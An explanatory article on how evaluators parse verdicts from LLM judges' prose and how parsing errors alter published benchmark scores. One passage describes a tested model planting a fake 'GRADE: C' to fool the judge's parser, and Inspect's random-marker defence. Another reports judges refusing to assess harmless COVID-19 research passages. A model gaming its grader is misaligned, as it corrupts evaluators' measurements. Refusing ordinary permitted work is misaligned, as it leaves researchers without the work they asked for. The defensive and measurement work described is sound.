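# Reading the Judge's Verdict: Errors Between a Model Judge's Text and the Reported Score

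## How a judged score is produced

A model judge is a language model that assesses the output of another language model. Researchers and AI developers use judges to mark answers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, and they publish the result as one figure, such as "71% correct". The judge usually writes ordinary prose, which can't be averaged, so other software has to find the verdict (the label the text gives as its conclusion, such as "correct", "incorrect" or "tie") and store it in a form a program can count. A fault in this reading step can change the published figure even when the tested model and the judge have both worked as intended.

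Many benchmarks don't need a judge. If a question has four options and the model must reply with a letter, a program can compare the letter with the key. Marking is harder when the model answers in its own words. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 expert-level questions with short, definite answers, but it still uses a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge, because a response may give a decimal where the key has a fraction.

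Open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no answer key. A rule-based program to mark the responses is extremely hard to write, and human raters are slow and expensive. To compare chat assistants on such requests, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote a set of 80 two-turn questions, MT-Bench, and had GPT-4 and other models judge the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* was the first systematic study of this approach, though they had already tried it in a blog post and other groups were trying it too. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

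In the comparisons between two assistants, the judge had to explain its view and then put the letter A, B or C in double square brackets. A short program searched the text for the bracketed letter but did not always find one. In a test of whether the order of the answers sways the judge, 1.2% to 3.8% of Claude-v1's outputs were in the wrong format, compared with 2.5% to 3.8% of GPT-3.5's and none of GPT-4's.

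### One answer, from response to average

In an invented example, the benchmark question is "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" and the reference answer is 1869. The tested model responds that work began in 1859 and that the canal opened to ships in November 1869. A program that searches for "1869" would pass this response, but it would also pass "not 1869 but 1871". So the evaluator sends the response to a model judge.

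What the judge receives is a prompt with several parts. Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a useful model here because UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents each of them: the original question, the tested model's response, a grading criterion (here, the reference answer) and the instructions. By default the instructions tell the judge to reason first and to finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A line in a prescribed form like this is a verdict line. The judge might write:

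> The response dates the opening to 1869, which matches the reference. The earlier date is not incorrect either, since it refers to the start of the work. GRADE: C

Inspect then extracts the verdict with a parser, a program that searches the judge's text by fixed rules. Parsers usually rely on regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns. *scorer_model*, the manual page for a similar grading tool in the R programming language, gives a short example: `(?i)GRADE\s*:\s*([CPI])(.*)$`. It matches the word "grade" in upper or lower case, then a colon with or without spaces around it, then one of the letters C, P (for partial credit) or I, which the parser keeps. Inspect's pattern takes the last grade in the text, because the judge may quote a "GRADE: C" that the tested model planted in its response before giving its own grade.

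The software converts a C to 1 and an I to 0, then averages the numbers over all the questions. The average depends on how the evaluator chooses to treat answers that received no grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring software hit an error, and one for which the judge's text contained no readable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it leaves the last two out of the calculation. An evaluator who counted both as wrong would report 0.25.

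Some benchmarks compute the published score with a formula other than a plain average. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, uses three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. With *c* correct answers, *n* questions and *a* attempts, the score equals 2*c* / (*n* + *a*). A model with 60 correct answers, 20 incorrect and 20 not attempted scores 120/180, or about 0.67. Suppose the reading step misreads ten of the "correct" verdicts. The score drops to 0.56 if it stores them as "incorrect", and to 0.59 if it stores them as "not attempted".

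### Why judges write prose

Some evaluators take the simpler approach of having the judge return only a label. The grading prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the original SimpleQA benchmark, ends with an instruction to return only a letter. *Cortex* (2026) has much the same instruction.

One argument for having a judge write prose is that a person can read it and see why the judge reached its verdict, which Zheng and colleagues counted among the main benefits of model judges. Another is that reasoning may improve the verdict. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases under the standard prompt. When it had to solve the question itself before grading, the failures fell to 6 of 20. The sample is tiny, and the standard prompt already included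 a request for a short explanation, so the comparison is between a little reasoning and more of it. Judges with and without written reasoning both remained in use. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests one judge that only states which response it prefers and another that writes its own reference answer, analyses both responses and then gives a verdict.

The effect is plausible because language models write one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A judge that must give its verdict in the first token has no written reasoning to build on.

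Judges also write prose when told not to. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told five small open-weight judges to answer with exactly one character. On the JudgeBench pairs, three Qwen3 models would not have opened with a verdict in both orders of the responses for 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the labels. In a separate check of pairs where the judge did open with a letter, up to 5.5% of the outputs went on to argue for the other response. Forcing a verdict from the first token changed the judges' accuracy by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions, but a program that reads only the opening letter will sometimes store a verdict that the rest of the text contradicts.

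### Binary, pairwise and scored verdicts

A binary verdict marks an answer as correct or wrong. For example, if a tested model is asked whether 91 is a prime number and replies "No, it is 7 times 13", the judge concludes "correct". *JudgeBoard* (2025) has the judge end with "My Judgement:" followed by "correct" or "wrong" between hash marks. Accuracy is the share of "correct" labels, so one reversed label on a benchmark of 100 questions changes it by one percentage point.

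In a pairwise verdict, the judge compares two responses. For example, two models might each draft an apology to a customer whose parcel went missing. The judge notes that draft A apologises but leaves out the refund, while draft B covers both. It then ends with "B". Evaluators usually turn these labels into a win rate. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and credited a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times, so one reading error can turn a win into a tie. One output may also contain several verdicts. In some conditions of *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, a complete output contains five verdicts, one for each criterion, each of which is A, B or a tie.

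A scored verdict is a number. For example, a judge might read a summary of a council meeting, remark that it is clear but omits the date of the vote and 2 of the 5 motions, and finish with "Rating: 7". The parser has to return the 7, not the 2 or the 5. MT-Bench's main score is the average of 160 ratings, one for each of two turns in 80 questions, on a scale of 1 to 10. The worst single misreading, a 1 stored as a 10, would therefore shift the score by about 0.06.

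### Extracting an answer, judging it, extracting a verdict

Producing a judged score can involve two extraction steps: extracting the tested model's answer before judging, and extracting the judge's verdict afterward. People often call both "answer extraction" or "parsing". In the Suez example, finding "1869" in the response is extraction of the answer, deciding that it matches the reference is judging, and finding the C in the judge's text is extraction of the verdict.

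*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) extracts answers and judges them in separate stages. In the first, a model call copies out the tested model's final answer and stated confidence, recording "ABSTAIN" if the model declined to answer. The second stage compares the extracted answer with the reference, matching options for multiple-choice questions and using another model call for free-form ones.

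A single call can also extract the answer and judge it. In *ActuBench*, a benchmark of actuarial problems (Schmidt, 2026), the judge returns four JSON fields: the final answer it found in the response, a short note of its reasoning, a yes or no on correctness, and a confidence figure. The judge must not solve the problem again or argue for a different answer. Combining the steps saves a call, but if the judge extracts the wrong answer, it may correctly reject something the tested model never gave as its final answer. The extracted answer is recorded, so it can be checked against the response. A program must still read the verdict out of the JSON.

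Schmidt's benchmark also has a multiple-choice half that uses no judge. A parser takes the first A, B, C or D in the tested model's reply. For five models it found no letter in any reply, and Schmidt left them out of the results, attributing the zeros to the software that connects to the models and not to their ability. Inspect treats a missing answer differently from a missing grade. If the tested model's reply lacks the required pattern, Inspect marks it "incorrect", but if the judge's text lacks a grade, Inspect leaves the item unscored.

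The word "judge" also causes confusion because some papers use it for a model that extracts another model's answer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) had models inspect code and open with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". The tested model wrote the verdict line itself, and three other models, called judges, read its analysis for the verdict as an alternative to a parser. Likewise, the "judge" in MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* extracts answers from tested models' responses and keeps the sentence each answer came from so that a person can check it. A model that only extracts answers, and is instructed not to assess the case afresh, is better called an extractor model.

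A second-level judge receives the question, the response and the first judge's assessment, and looks for mistakes in that assessment. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), it may correct or revise the original judgment. An extractor model that did the same would be making an error, even if the new verdict were better.

### What the reading step can return

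For a judge's text on the Suez question, reading can end in four ways:

| Result | End of the judge's text | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | "The year matches. GRADE: C" | correct |
| Misreading | "The response is incorrect." | correct |
| Parse failure | "The year matches, so I would accept this." | none |
| Abstention recorded as such | "The response declines to name a year: not attempted." | not attempted |

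"Right" here means faithful to the judge's text. If the judge wrongly accepts 1859 as the opening year and the parser stores "correct", the parser has read the text accurately, and a better parser cannot fix the judge's mistake. It is also a misreading if the judge's text gives no final verdict and the software supplies a label anyway.

Parse failures are easier to notice than misreadings because they leave a label missing, whereas a misreading produces a label that looks normal. The misreading in the table can occur when a program finds "correct" inside "incorrect", as in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). An evaluator can also hide a parse failure by filling in a default label. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) automatically labels a question "not attempted" when the judge breaks the output format, so nobody can tell from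 the label alone whether the tested model declined to answer or the judge made a formatting error.

### Three views and four questions

Some evaluators use fixed rules to extract a label from the judge's text. *SLMJury* (2026) tries six patterns in order of reliability and stores "Undefined" if none of them matches. Others, such as MedVision, use a second model to read the text, reasoning that a model can interpret wording that the rules don't cover. A third option is to restrict what the judge may write. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports parse failures on about 24% of one judge's outputs and almost none of another's, and recommends a fixed output schema. Software can enforce a schema by constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format.

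The choice between these views depends on four questions. How much does the reading step change reported scores in practice? How should an evaluator count items with missing verdicts? Do extra judges, or checks that two readings agree, catch the errors? How much of the error in a reported score can a sample of human labels correct?

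## Ways a verdict is lost, reversed or invented

The simplest parsers look for a word such as "correct" anywhere in the judge's text. They fail when the word sits inside a longer one with the opposite meaning, such as "incorrect". *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes in full a case of this bug that arose during its study of how easily small models give up a right answer.

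They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They then challenged its answers with a line such as "Are you sure?" and let it answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answer Qwen finally stood by and chose one of four labels: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED (Qwen dropped its answer without settling on another) or UNCLEAR.

The first pilot run produced 190 CORRECT, 0 INCORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and 0 UNCLEAR, and reported 100% accuracy for the model's initial answers. The parser checked for "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", so it stored a pass whenever the judge wrote "INCORRECT".

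The bug caused no crash and left no label missing, but it was visible in the totals, which counted every trivia answer as correct. A model this small could not have answered them all correctly (in a later screening on 300 questions, it got 46.6% right). The researchers had also read transcripts in which it settled on a wrong answer, "Venus", so they knew that at least some verdicts should have been INCORRECT.

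The researchers fixed the parser by testing for INCORRECT first and matching only whole words. Because they had saved the conversations, they did not have to repeat the hours of computing needed to generate them. Grading them again took a few minutes and roughly 1,000 judge calls per model. An evaluator who also saves the judge's text can run a corrected parser on it without calling the judge again. This is not possible for *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), because the researchers kept 9,060 parsed verdicts but only digests of the raw outputs, which are short fingerprints that cannot be turned back into text.

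Other pairs of labels have the same problem. "Unsafe" contains "safe", so the parser in *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of judges that label responses safe or unsafe, looks for UNSAFE first. Taken literally, its rules would still read a verdict line of "not safe" as safe, because the first rule finds "safe" and the search ends before it reaches a later rule with a pattern for "not safe". Matching whole words doesn't prevent this error, or the same one with "not correct".

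Searching the tested model's response for the reference answer, as in the Suez example, is unreliable for a similar reason. In the trivia study, replacing such a search with the judge changed 134 of 772 labels for the Qwen model and 170 of 792 for a small Llama model.

### First match or last match

Judges often mention several labels on the way to a verdict. Suppose a judge comparing two customer apologies writes:

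> At first sight A is better because it is shorter, but it leaves out the refund, so my verdict is B.

A parser that takes the first match stores A, which reverses the verdict, while one that takes the last match stores B. For this reason, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the Arena-Hard benchmark's judge, uses the last match, as do *SLMJury* and Inspect.

Taking the last match gives the wrong verdict when the judge writes another grade after its own. "GRADE: C. Had the response said 1859, I would have given GRADE: I" is read as incorrect. Some parsers start from the front, such as the one in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, which begins with the first quoted value of a verdict field. The parser for *PRIMEAPE* is stricter than either kind. It does not let a labelled rationale override an earlier verdict, and it rejects an output with conflicting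 decisions, which loses a verdict but makes the loss visible.

Taking the last match also doesn't always protect against a "GRADE: C" that the tested model planted in its response. If the judge quotes the planted grade and then hits its output limit before giving its own, the planted grade is the last match. According to UK AISI, Inspect's default prompts add another safeguard by marking the start and end of the response with a random code generated for that grading request. The tested model wrote its response before the code existed, so it can't forge a marker and pass off its own text as part of the instructions. Inspect's pattern also ignores words like "downgrade:", which a substring match would mistake for the "GRADE:" label of the verdict line.

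### Bold type around the verdict

Language models often format their text, and the asterisks that mark bold type can stop a parser from finding a verdict. In *Introduce regex for small differences of formatting from judge*, wprazuch (2025), a developer on NVIDIA's model evaluation toolkit NeMo Skills, reported that the GPT-4o judge sometimes put the word "Judgement" in bold, producing `**Judgement**: yes`. The parser was looking for `Judgement:`, and the asterisks between the word and the colon prevented a match, so it marked the answer as wrong.

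After the fix, one model's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 5.70% to 10.24%, and its score on the maths questions rose from 8.91% to 16.39%, although the judge's verdicts had not changed. The error could only lower the score, because the parser counted every bold verdict it missed as "wrong", which was still the right label when the verdict was "no".

A parser has to handle many variants of the verdict format. Inspect's current pattern accepts bold or bracketed labels, an equals sign in place of the colon, the wide colon used in Chinese and Japanese text, invisible formatting characters, and a "GRADE" heading with the letter alone on the next line.

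### Truncated text, broken JSON and empty JSON

Evaluators cap the length of a judge's output, so a judge that reasons before giving its verdict may reach the cap while still reasoning and never give the verdict. This caused the roughly 24% of parse failures in *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

Truncation normally causes a parse failure, but a lenient parser can extract a wrong verdict instead. The last of the six rules in *SLMJury* takes the final "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text as the verdict. If a judge's output is cut off after "The first step is correct, but the second", that rule would store "correct" even though the judge never gave that verdict.

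Many evaluators ask for JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside curly brackets, because programs can read it reliably if the judge writes it correctly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) anticipates judges wrapping the JSON in code markers, putting a sentence before it, or renaming a field, such as writing "classification" for "label". If the judge renames the field that holds the verdict, a parser looking for the original name can lose every verdict in a run.

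Their parser strips the code markers, takes the first passage in curly brackets and translates the common variants of field names. If that fails, it searches the text for any allowed label, and if it finds none, it stores "unknown". An "unknown" counts as a safety failure of the tested model, so a formatting error by the judge can make that model look less safe. The researchers note that counting "unknown" differently would not have changed the results on their own data.

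The language of the material can matter a great deal. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had models write code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Eight judges then returned JSON listing any errors they found in the comments, from a set of 26 types. The researchers traced parse failures to malformed JSON, repetition that ran into the output limit, and refusals that broke the format.

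Most judges rarely failed, but gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, failed on more than 20% of prompts. LongCat Flash Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, failed more often in all five languages when the prompt took it through a series of reasoning steps. Qwen3-VL-235B was close to perfect in most settings but often failed in Greek with the same kind of prompt.

Qwen3-VL-235B had a different problem in Polish and Dutch. With the reasoning prompt, more than 60% of its Polish outputs and more than 80% of its Dutch outputs were valid JSON with empty fields. Such outputs parse normally. They are especially risky when the judge's task is to list errors, because a program that counts the errors finds none and may treat the comment as flawless. An evaluator who tested this judge only in a setting where it worked would not have seen either problem.

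### What a short format test can miss

One obvious precaution is to check whether a judge can follow the format before using it. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, did so with 37 general-purpose models, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025. They asked for four formats:

- an explanation followed by the verdict at the end
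- the verdict in double square brackets, anywhere in the output
- valid JSON somewhere in the output, with other text allowed around it
- JSON and nothing else

Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably used the brackets and returned JSON inside other text. Few consistently returned only JSON, and the instruction to put the verdict at the end gave mixed results, which is a problem for parsers that expect a verdict line there.

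Biskupski and Kleber chose JSON with other text allowed, and kept only models that produced it in at least 90% of responses, which cut the field from 37 models to 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names and verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber did not want to lose such a prominent model so early, so they made their parser more tolerant of errors. Whether a model counts as a usable judge can therefore depend on how much work goes into the parser.

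The test used only 15 items, all from a dataset about harm to a brand's reputation. With one response per item, the 90% threshold allows a single failure. A model that breaks the format one time in five would still pass about one time in six, if its failures are independent. Biskupski and Kleber picked these items because they contain nothing offensive, so that models would not refuse the task. This was a sensible way to isolate formatting, but the test could not show how the judges would behave on harmful material.

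The later rounds covered eight datasets with 534 items. Most of the 12 remaining models produced well-formed output about 99% of the time, except on a set of 34 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Each item in this set contains two questions and two answers. When the prompt also included worked examples, models of up to 32 billion parameters returned well-formed output in 74% to 85% of cases. That is only five to nine failures, so the exact rates mean little. But the proprietary models did not have this problem with the same items, and a test on 15 short, harmless texts did not reveal it.

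### Labels that nobody defined

A judge can follow the format and still return a label that isn't on the list. In one of Biskupski and Kleber's tasks, the judge had to label two short statements "similar" if they meant the same thing and "not_similar" if they didn't. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral-NeMo 12B sometimes answered "somewhat_similar".

A hedged answer may well be the most honest one for some items, but the scoring program has no category for it. A strict parser reports a failure, while a parser that searches for the word "similar" records the hedge as a firm yes.

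A judge asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 might write "7 or 8", and a parser will then store 7, 8 or nothing, depending on its rules. Judges also copy the answer template without filling it in. The *PRIMEAPE* parser treats the unfilled list "A/B/Tie" as invalid but accepts "A/B/Tie: B", where the judge has copied the list and then chosen B. A parser that took the first letter would store A in both cases. In a benchmark where the order of the responses matters, a judge that kept copying the template would then appear to strongly prefer whichever response came first.

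### Refusals and content filters

Evaluators who test models for safety have to show the judge harmful text. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, the Gemini models and especially Llama 3.3 70B occasionally refused to assess it. These refusals appeared as formatting errors because the models declined in ordinary prose instead of returning the requested JSON.

A loose parser can invent a verdict here too. If the allowed labels are "harmful" and "not_harmful" and the judge writes "I can't help with harmful content", a search for "harmful" finds a match. The program then stores a verdict on a response the judge declined to assess.

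A content filter is separate software run by the company that hosts the model, and it can block a request before the model produces anything. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, from their study because filters blocked so many of their prompts.

Judges also refuse to assess material that most people would find harmless. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked judges which of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research better answered a query. Out of 1,000 calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 583 verdicts, refused 249 times and returned 168 outputs that the parser couldn't read. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

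A program that put every output without a verdict into one category would count Sonnet's 249 refusals as format failures and report a failure rate of 41.7%. The real rate is 22.4%, or 168 of the 751 calls Sonnet attempted. That is still high, and it depended heavily on the prompt, with 32.7% of outputs unreadable under one wording and 12.2% under the other. The researchers had already noticed that two of their five prompts for this task did not insist on a one-token answer. Better wording might therefore recover some of the 168 verdicts, but it is less clear that it would reduce the refusals.

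Keeping the two apart takes some care because companies mark refusals differently. Anthropic's software returns the stop reason "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format return "content_filter", and Google's return "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that checks for only one of these formats will report no refusals from the other companies' models.

### Text that contradicts its own verdict line

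Sometimes the judge's text itself supports two verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber give an example in which Qwen2.5 7B was the judge. A user had asked how to steal valuable art from museums, and the tested model had replied that this was illegal and advised against it. The judge wrote that the response avoided illegal content, then objected that it did not completely avoid giving information that someone could misuse, and returned "not_illegal". The label is right, but half of the explanation supports the opposite one. The researchers checked a sample of explanations by hand and found that 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's were of high quality, compared with up to 98% of GPT-4o's.

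Cichoń and Dmitruk found a more extreme case among models that inspected code and wrote their own verdict lines. It was an "abliterated" version of gpt-oss-20b, edited to stop it refusing requests. The model wrote "vulnerable" in its verdict line for both halves of 99% of the code pairs. Three extractor models read its full analysis and agreed with that line on only 63% to 66% of samples. For the typical model in the study, agreement was between 96.8% and 99.9%, depending on the extractor.

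For about a third of this model's outputs, then, a parser and an extractor model would store different labels, and neither would be malfunctioning. The parser is faithful to the line and the extractor to the analysis. Faithfulness to the text can't settle the matter when the text commits to both labels. (Extractor models also tend to supply a verdict where there is no verdict line at all.)

### Which errors show

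Whether an error comes to light depends less on what the judge wrote than on what the software does next.

| Failure | What an evaluator can see | What hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Output cut off | No label; output at the length limit | A fallback rule picks a word from the unfinished reasoning |
| Broken JSON | No label; a parsing error | A text search supplies a label |
| Markup around the verdict | No label | A default counts the missing verdict as "incorrect" |
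| Undefined label | A label outside the list | A substring search maps it to an allowed one |
| Refusal or content filter | A refusal flag, or empty text | The software files it under formatting errors or wrong answers |
| Valid but empty JSON | Nothing, unless the program checks the fields | The program treats an empty list as "no errors" |
| "Correct" found in "incorrect" | Nothing in any single label | Already silent |
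| Wrong choice of first or last match | Nothing in any single label | Already silent |
| Verdict line at odds with the analysis | Nothing, unless someone reads the full text | Already silent |

A low rate of parse failures is weak evidence that the reading step works. The parser in *Context Over Content* assigned a label to all 18,240 judgments, but this doesn't show that the labels matched the judge's verdicts. If the parser found no keyword or familiar phrase, it converted a numerical score into a label, and as a last resort it sent the text to GPT-4o-mini for classification.

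Checking the totals for impossible values takes almost no effort and catches errors as large as the TriviaQA bug, but not small ones. If that parser had reversed only 4 verdicts out of 200 instead of every INCORRECT one, the counts would have looked ordinary. Even a large error can pass if the result is believable. A perfect score on trivia questions is absurd for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but a weaker model might really get 5.70% on an exam as hard as Humanity's Last Exam. The judge had actually accepted almost twice as many answers as that score reflects.

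## The case for fixed parsing rules

Most of these errors arise because the parser has to interpret loose text. An evaluator can reduce this interpretation by requiring a verdict line, publishing the rule used to parse it, and treating anything that can't be parsed under that rule as a missing verdict.

The main advantage of a parser is that it can't correct the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks an answer about when the Suez Canal opened, an extractor model trained on the correct date might report the right verdict instead of the judge's, despite its instructions. *SLMJury* and *PRIMEAPE* both measure how well models judge, so correcting the judges' mistakes when reading their verdicts would ruin the measurement.

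A parser also gives the same label every time it reads the same text. *SLMJury* tested 16 small models as judges of answers to questions with a known key. The top two, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, reached 89.55% and 89.51% accuracy over 64,824 judgments each, a gap of about 26 judgments. If the reading step changed a few dozen labels from run to run, the two could swap places even though neither had written a new word. (The gap is well within sampling error, but a rerun on the same text should at least reproduce it.)

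Anyone can read a published rule and work out by hand how it will parse a given sentence. For example, the default rule for maths benchmarks in NVIDIA NeMo's *Math (natural language)* takes the answer from the last `\boxed{}` field, which is typesetting code that draws a frame around its contents. An evaluator whose prompt specifies "Final answer:" instead can supply a matching pattern.

Fixed parsing rules save the cost of an extractor model, but for most research groups this is a weak reason to choose them. *PRIMEAPE* used 396,900 judge calls, at an estimated cost of $660 or more. An extractor would add a call for each output, but it would mainly have to read the 50 million tokens the judges wrote, not the 390 million in their prompts. Few research groups would give up an extractor to save that much. The saving matters more to a developer who repeats an evaluation on every new version of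 a model.

### SLMJury's six levels

Judges don't always write the required line, so many parsers have fallback rules. The parser in *SLMJury* has six levels and stops at the first one that matches. The table gives an invented example for each level.

| Level | What the parser looks for | Stated confidence | Example | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boxed | The verdict in a `\boxed{}` field | High | `The totals match. \boxed{CORRECT}` | Correct |
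| 2. Bold | The verdict in bold type | High | `The student lost a minus sign. **INCORRECT**` | Incorrect |
| 3. Labelled | A phrase such as "verdict:" or "my judgement:" before it | Medium | "My judgement: correct" | Correct |
| 4. First word | A response or first line that opens with the verdict | Medium | "Incorrect. The reference gives 12." | Incorrect |
| 5. Sentence pattern | A template such as "the solution is ..." | Medium | "Both give 12, so the solution is correct." | Correct |
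| 6. Last keyword | The last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere | Low | "Every step holds and the total looks correct to me." | Correct |

The parser gives a verdict's form priority over its position in the text, and takes the last match only within a level. If a judge writes `\boxed{INCORRECT}` and then adds "Wait, 0.5 equals 1/2, so the solution is correct," the parser stores "Incorrect" because it finds the box at an earlier level and never reaches level 5.

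Level 6 avoids the substring bug by ignoring any "correct" that follows the letters "in". But the published description includes no check for negation, so "I cannot call this solution correct" would be parsed as "Correct", and "I can find nothing incorrect here" as "Incorrect". Level 4 has a similar weakness. It would parse "Correct method, but the total should be 12" as "Correct" because of the opening word, even though the judge is rejecting the answer.

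How much this matters depends on how the judge writes. *SLMJury* ran judges in two settings. In the first, judges had up to 8,192 tokens to reason before boxing their verdict, and level 1 parsed most of the outputs. In the second, they were limited to 10 tokens and told to answer in one word, and levels 4 to 6 parsed most of the outputs. A bare "Correct" is hard to misread, so the risk in the second setting comes from judges that ignore the instruction and start a sentence.

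The share of outputs that received a label exceeded 99.8% for the best judges. The lowest share was 94.02%, for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in the 10-token setting. *SLMJury* calls this share the "instruction following rate", which is misleading because a judge that ignored the box and mentioned "correct" in passing would still count as having followed the instruction.

### Tolerant of layout, strict about meaning

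The *PRIMEAPE* parser has no equivalent of level 6. Its judges compare two responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and should write lines such as "Relevance: A". The parser accepts criterion names in English or in translation, "Response A" for "A", and several ways of writing "Tie". If the judge assesses one criterion per call, the parser also accepts a verdict alone on the last line.

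The parser rejects ambiguous or conflicting verdicts, as well as any output longer than 10,000 characters. It also never infers a verdict from free text. If a judge writes only "I slightly prefer the tone of the second response", the parser returns nothing, although a person would know what the judge meant.

Tolerating differences in layout lets the parser recover many verdicts. When judges assessed all five criteria in one call, 76.9% of outputs followed the requested format exactly, but the parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts outputs and the second counts verdicts, with five expected per output. The calls that asked for one verdict and no explanation allow a direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the format exactly in 72.9% of these calls, and the parser found a verdict in 99.8%. For Phi-4-mini, a much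 smaller model, the figures were 8.1% and 69.3%.

Even a cautious parser has to be fairly flexible, and it still misses some verdicts. In the five-criterion calls, it recovered 62.7% of Phi-4-mini's verdicts and all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *PRIMEAPE* counts the missing verdicts as errors, so a judge's score there reflects its formatting as well as its judgment.

A parser that also interprets prose loses fewer verdicts but misreads more. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers and gives a clean verdict line for 900. For the other 100 it writes only prose, accepting 60 answers and rejecting 40. Ten of the rejections use a phrase like "I cannot call this correct". A strict parser returns 100 blanks. If the evaluator counts blanks as "incorrect", the reported accuracy is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's verdicts imply. A last-keyword rule that misreads only those ten rejections leaves no blanks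 and gives an accuracy 1 point too high.

The tolerant rule comes closer here, but it could do much worse with a different mix of phrases, and nothing flags its errors. The evaluator can at least read the 100 blanks and decide what to do with them.

### Strict and flexible extraction in one harness

An evaluator can run a strict parsing rule and a tolerant one side by side. The harness described in EleutherAI's *lm eval* tests language models on academic benchmarks, using extraction steps called filters. According to EleutherAI's *Filters*, one task can define several named sequences of filters that all run on the same model outputs, and each sequence gets its own row in the results. These filters mostly extract the tested model's answer, but the same method applies to a judge's verdict.

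Row names can mislead. In one example from EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, the "strict-match" sequence looks for "The answer is" followed by digits and compares those digits with the key. The "flexible-match" sequence compares the whole response with the key, ignoring only capitalization. If the key is 42 and the model writes "The answer is 42", the response is correct under "strict-match" but wrong under "flexible-match".

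The example shows how the settings work, and nobody has to copy it. But "flexible" means something quite different in XTuner, a library for training language models. Its flexible method takes the last number in the text, while its strict method requires four hash signs before the number. Readers can't tell which rule a paper used if it reports only "flexible extraction", so the paper needs to print the pattern.

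EleutherAI's *Custom Metrics & Filters* documentation shows how a tolerant rule can hide a parse failure. A sample filter takes the first number it finds, so "In 3 steps I get 42" becomes 3. If it finds no number, it returns an empty string, which the sample metric scores as 0, the same as a wrong answer.

### 0% and 76% from the same outputs

The main objection to fixed rules is that a trivial mismatch can wipe out a whole score. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, retrained a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to read entries from computer security logs and report several fields, including the type of threat and its severity. They ran two parsers on the same 50 outputs:

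| Field | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Threat type | 0% | 76% |
| Severity | 58% | 58% |

The strict parser looked for `THREAT_TYPE`, with an underscore, because the training examples used that name. The model wrote "Threat Type", with a space. The parser ignored case, so it could match "Severity" to `SEVERITY`, but it couldn't match a space to an underscore. It therefore found no threat type in any output, and the scoring program marked all 50 as wrong. The unchanged severity score helps show that the outputs were the same and that the error came from how the parser read one field.

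The tested model wrote the fields itself, without a judge, but a judge's verdict line can fail in the same way. EleutherAI's harness may have had a similar problem. According to a 2024 entry in EleutherAI's *Releases*, one model's score on a reasoning benchmark rose from 0% to 42% after an update to the parsing rules. The update also changed the prompts, so parsing may explain only part of the rise.

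The study by Garware and Zisad is small, with one model and 50 items. Its tolerant parser accepted a space and also mapped detailed labels to broad categories, so "sql injection - union" became "SQL INJECTION". A parser that fixed only the underscore might have scored below 76%, because some of the model's detailed labels might not have matched the answer key. Results for the severity field don't separate the effects of the two changes, because that field has only four possible values and needs little mapping.

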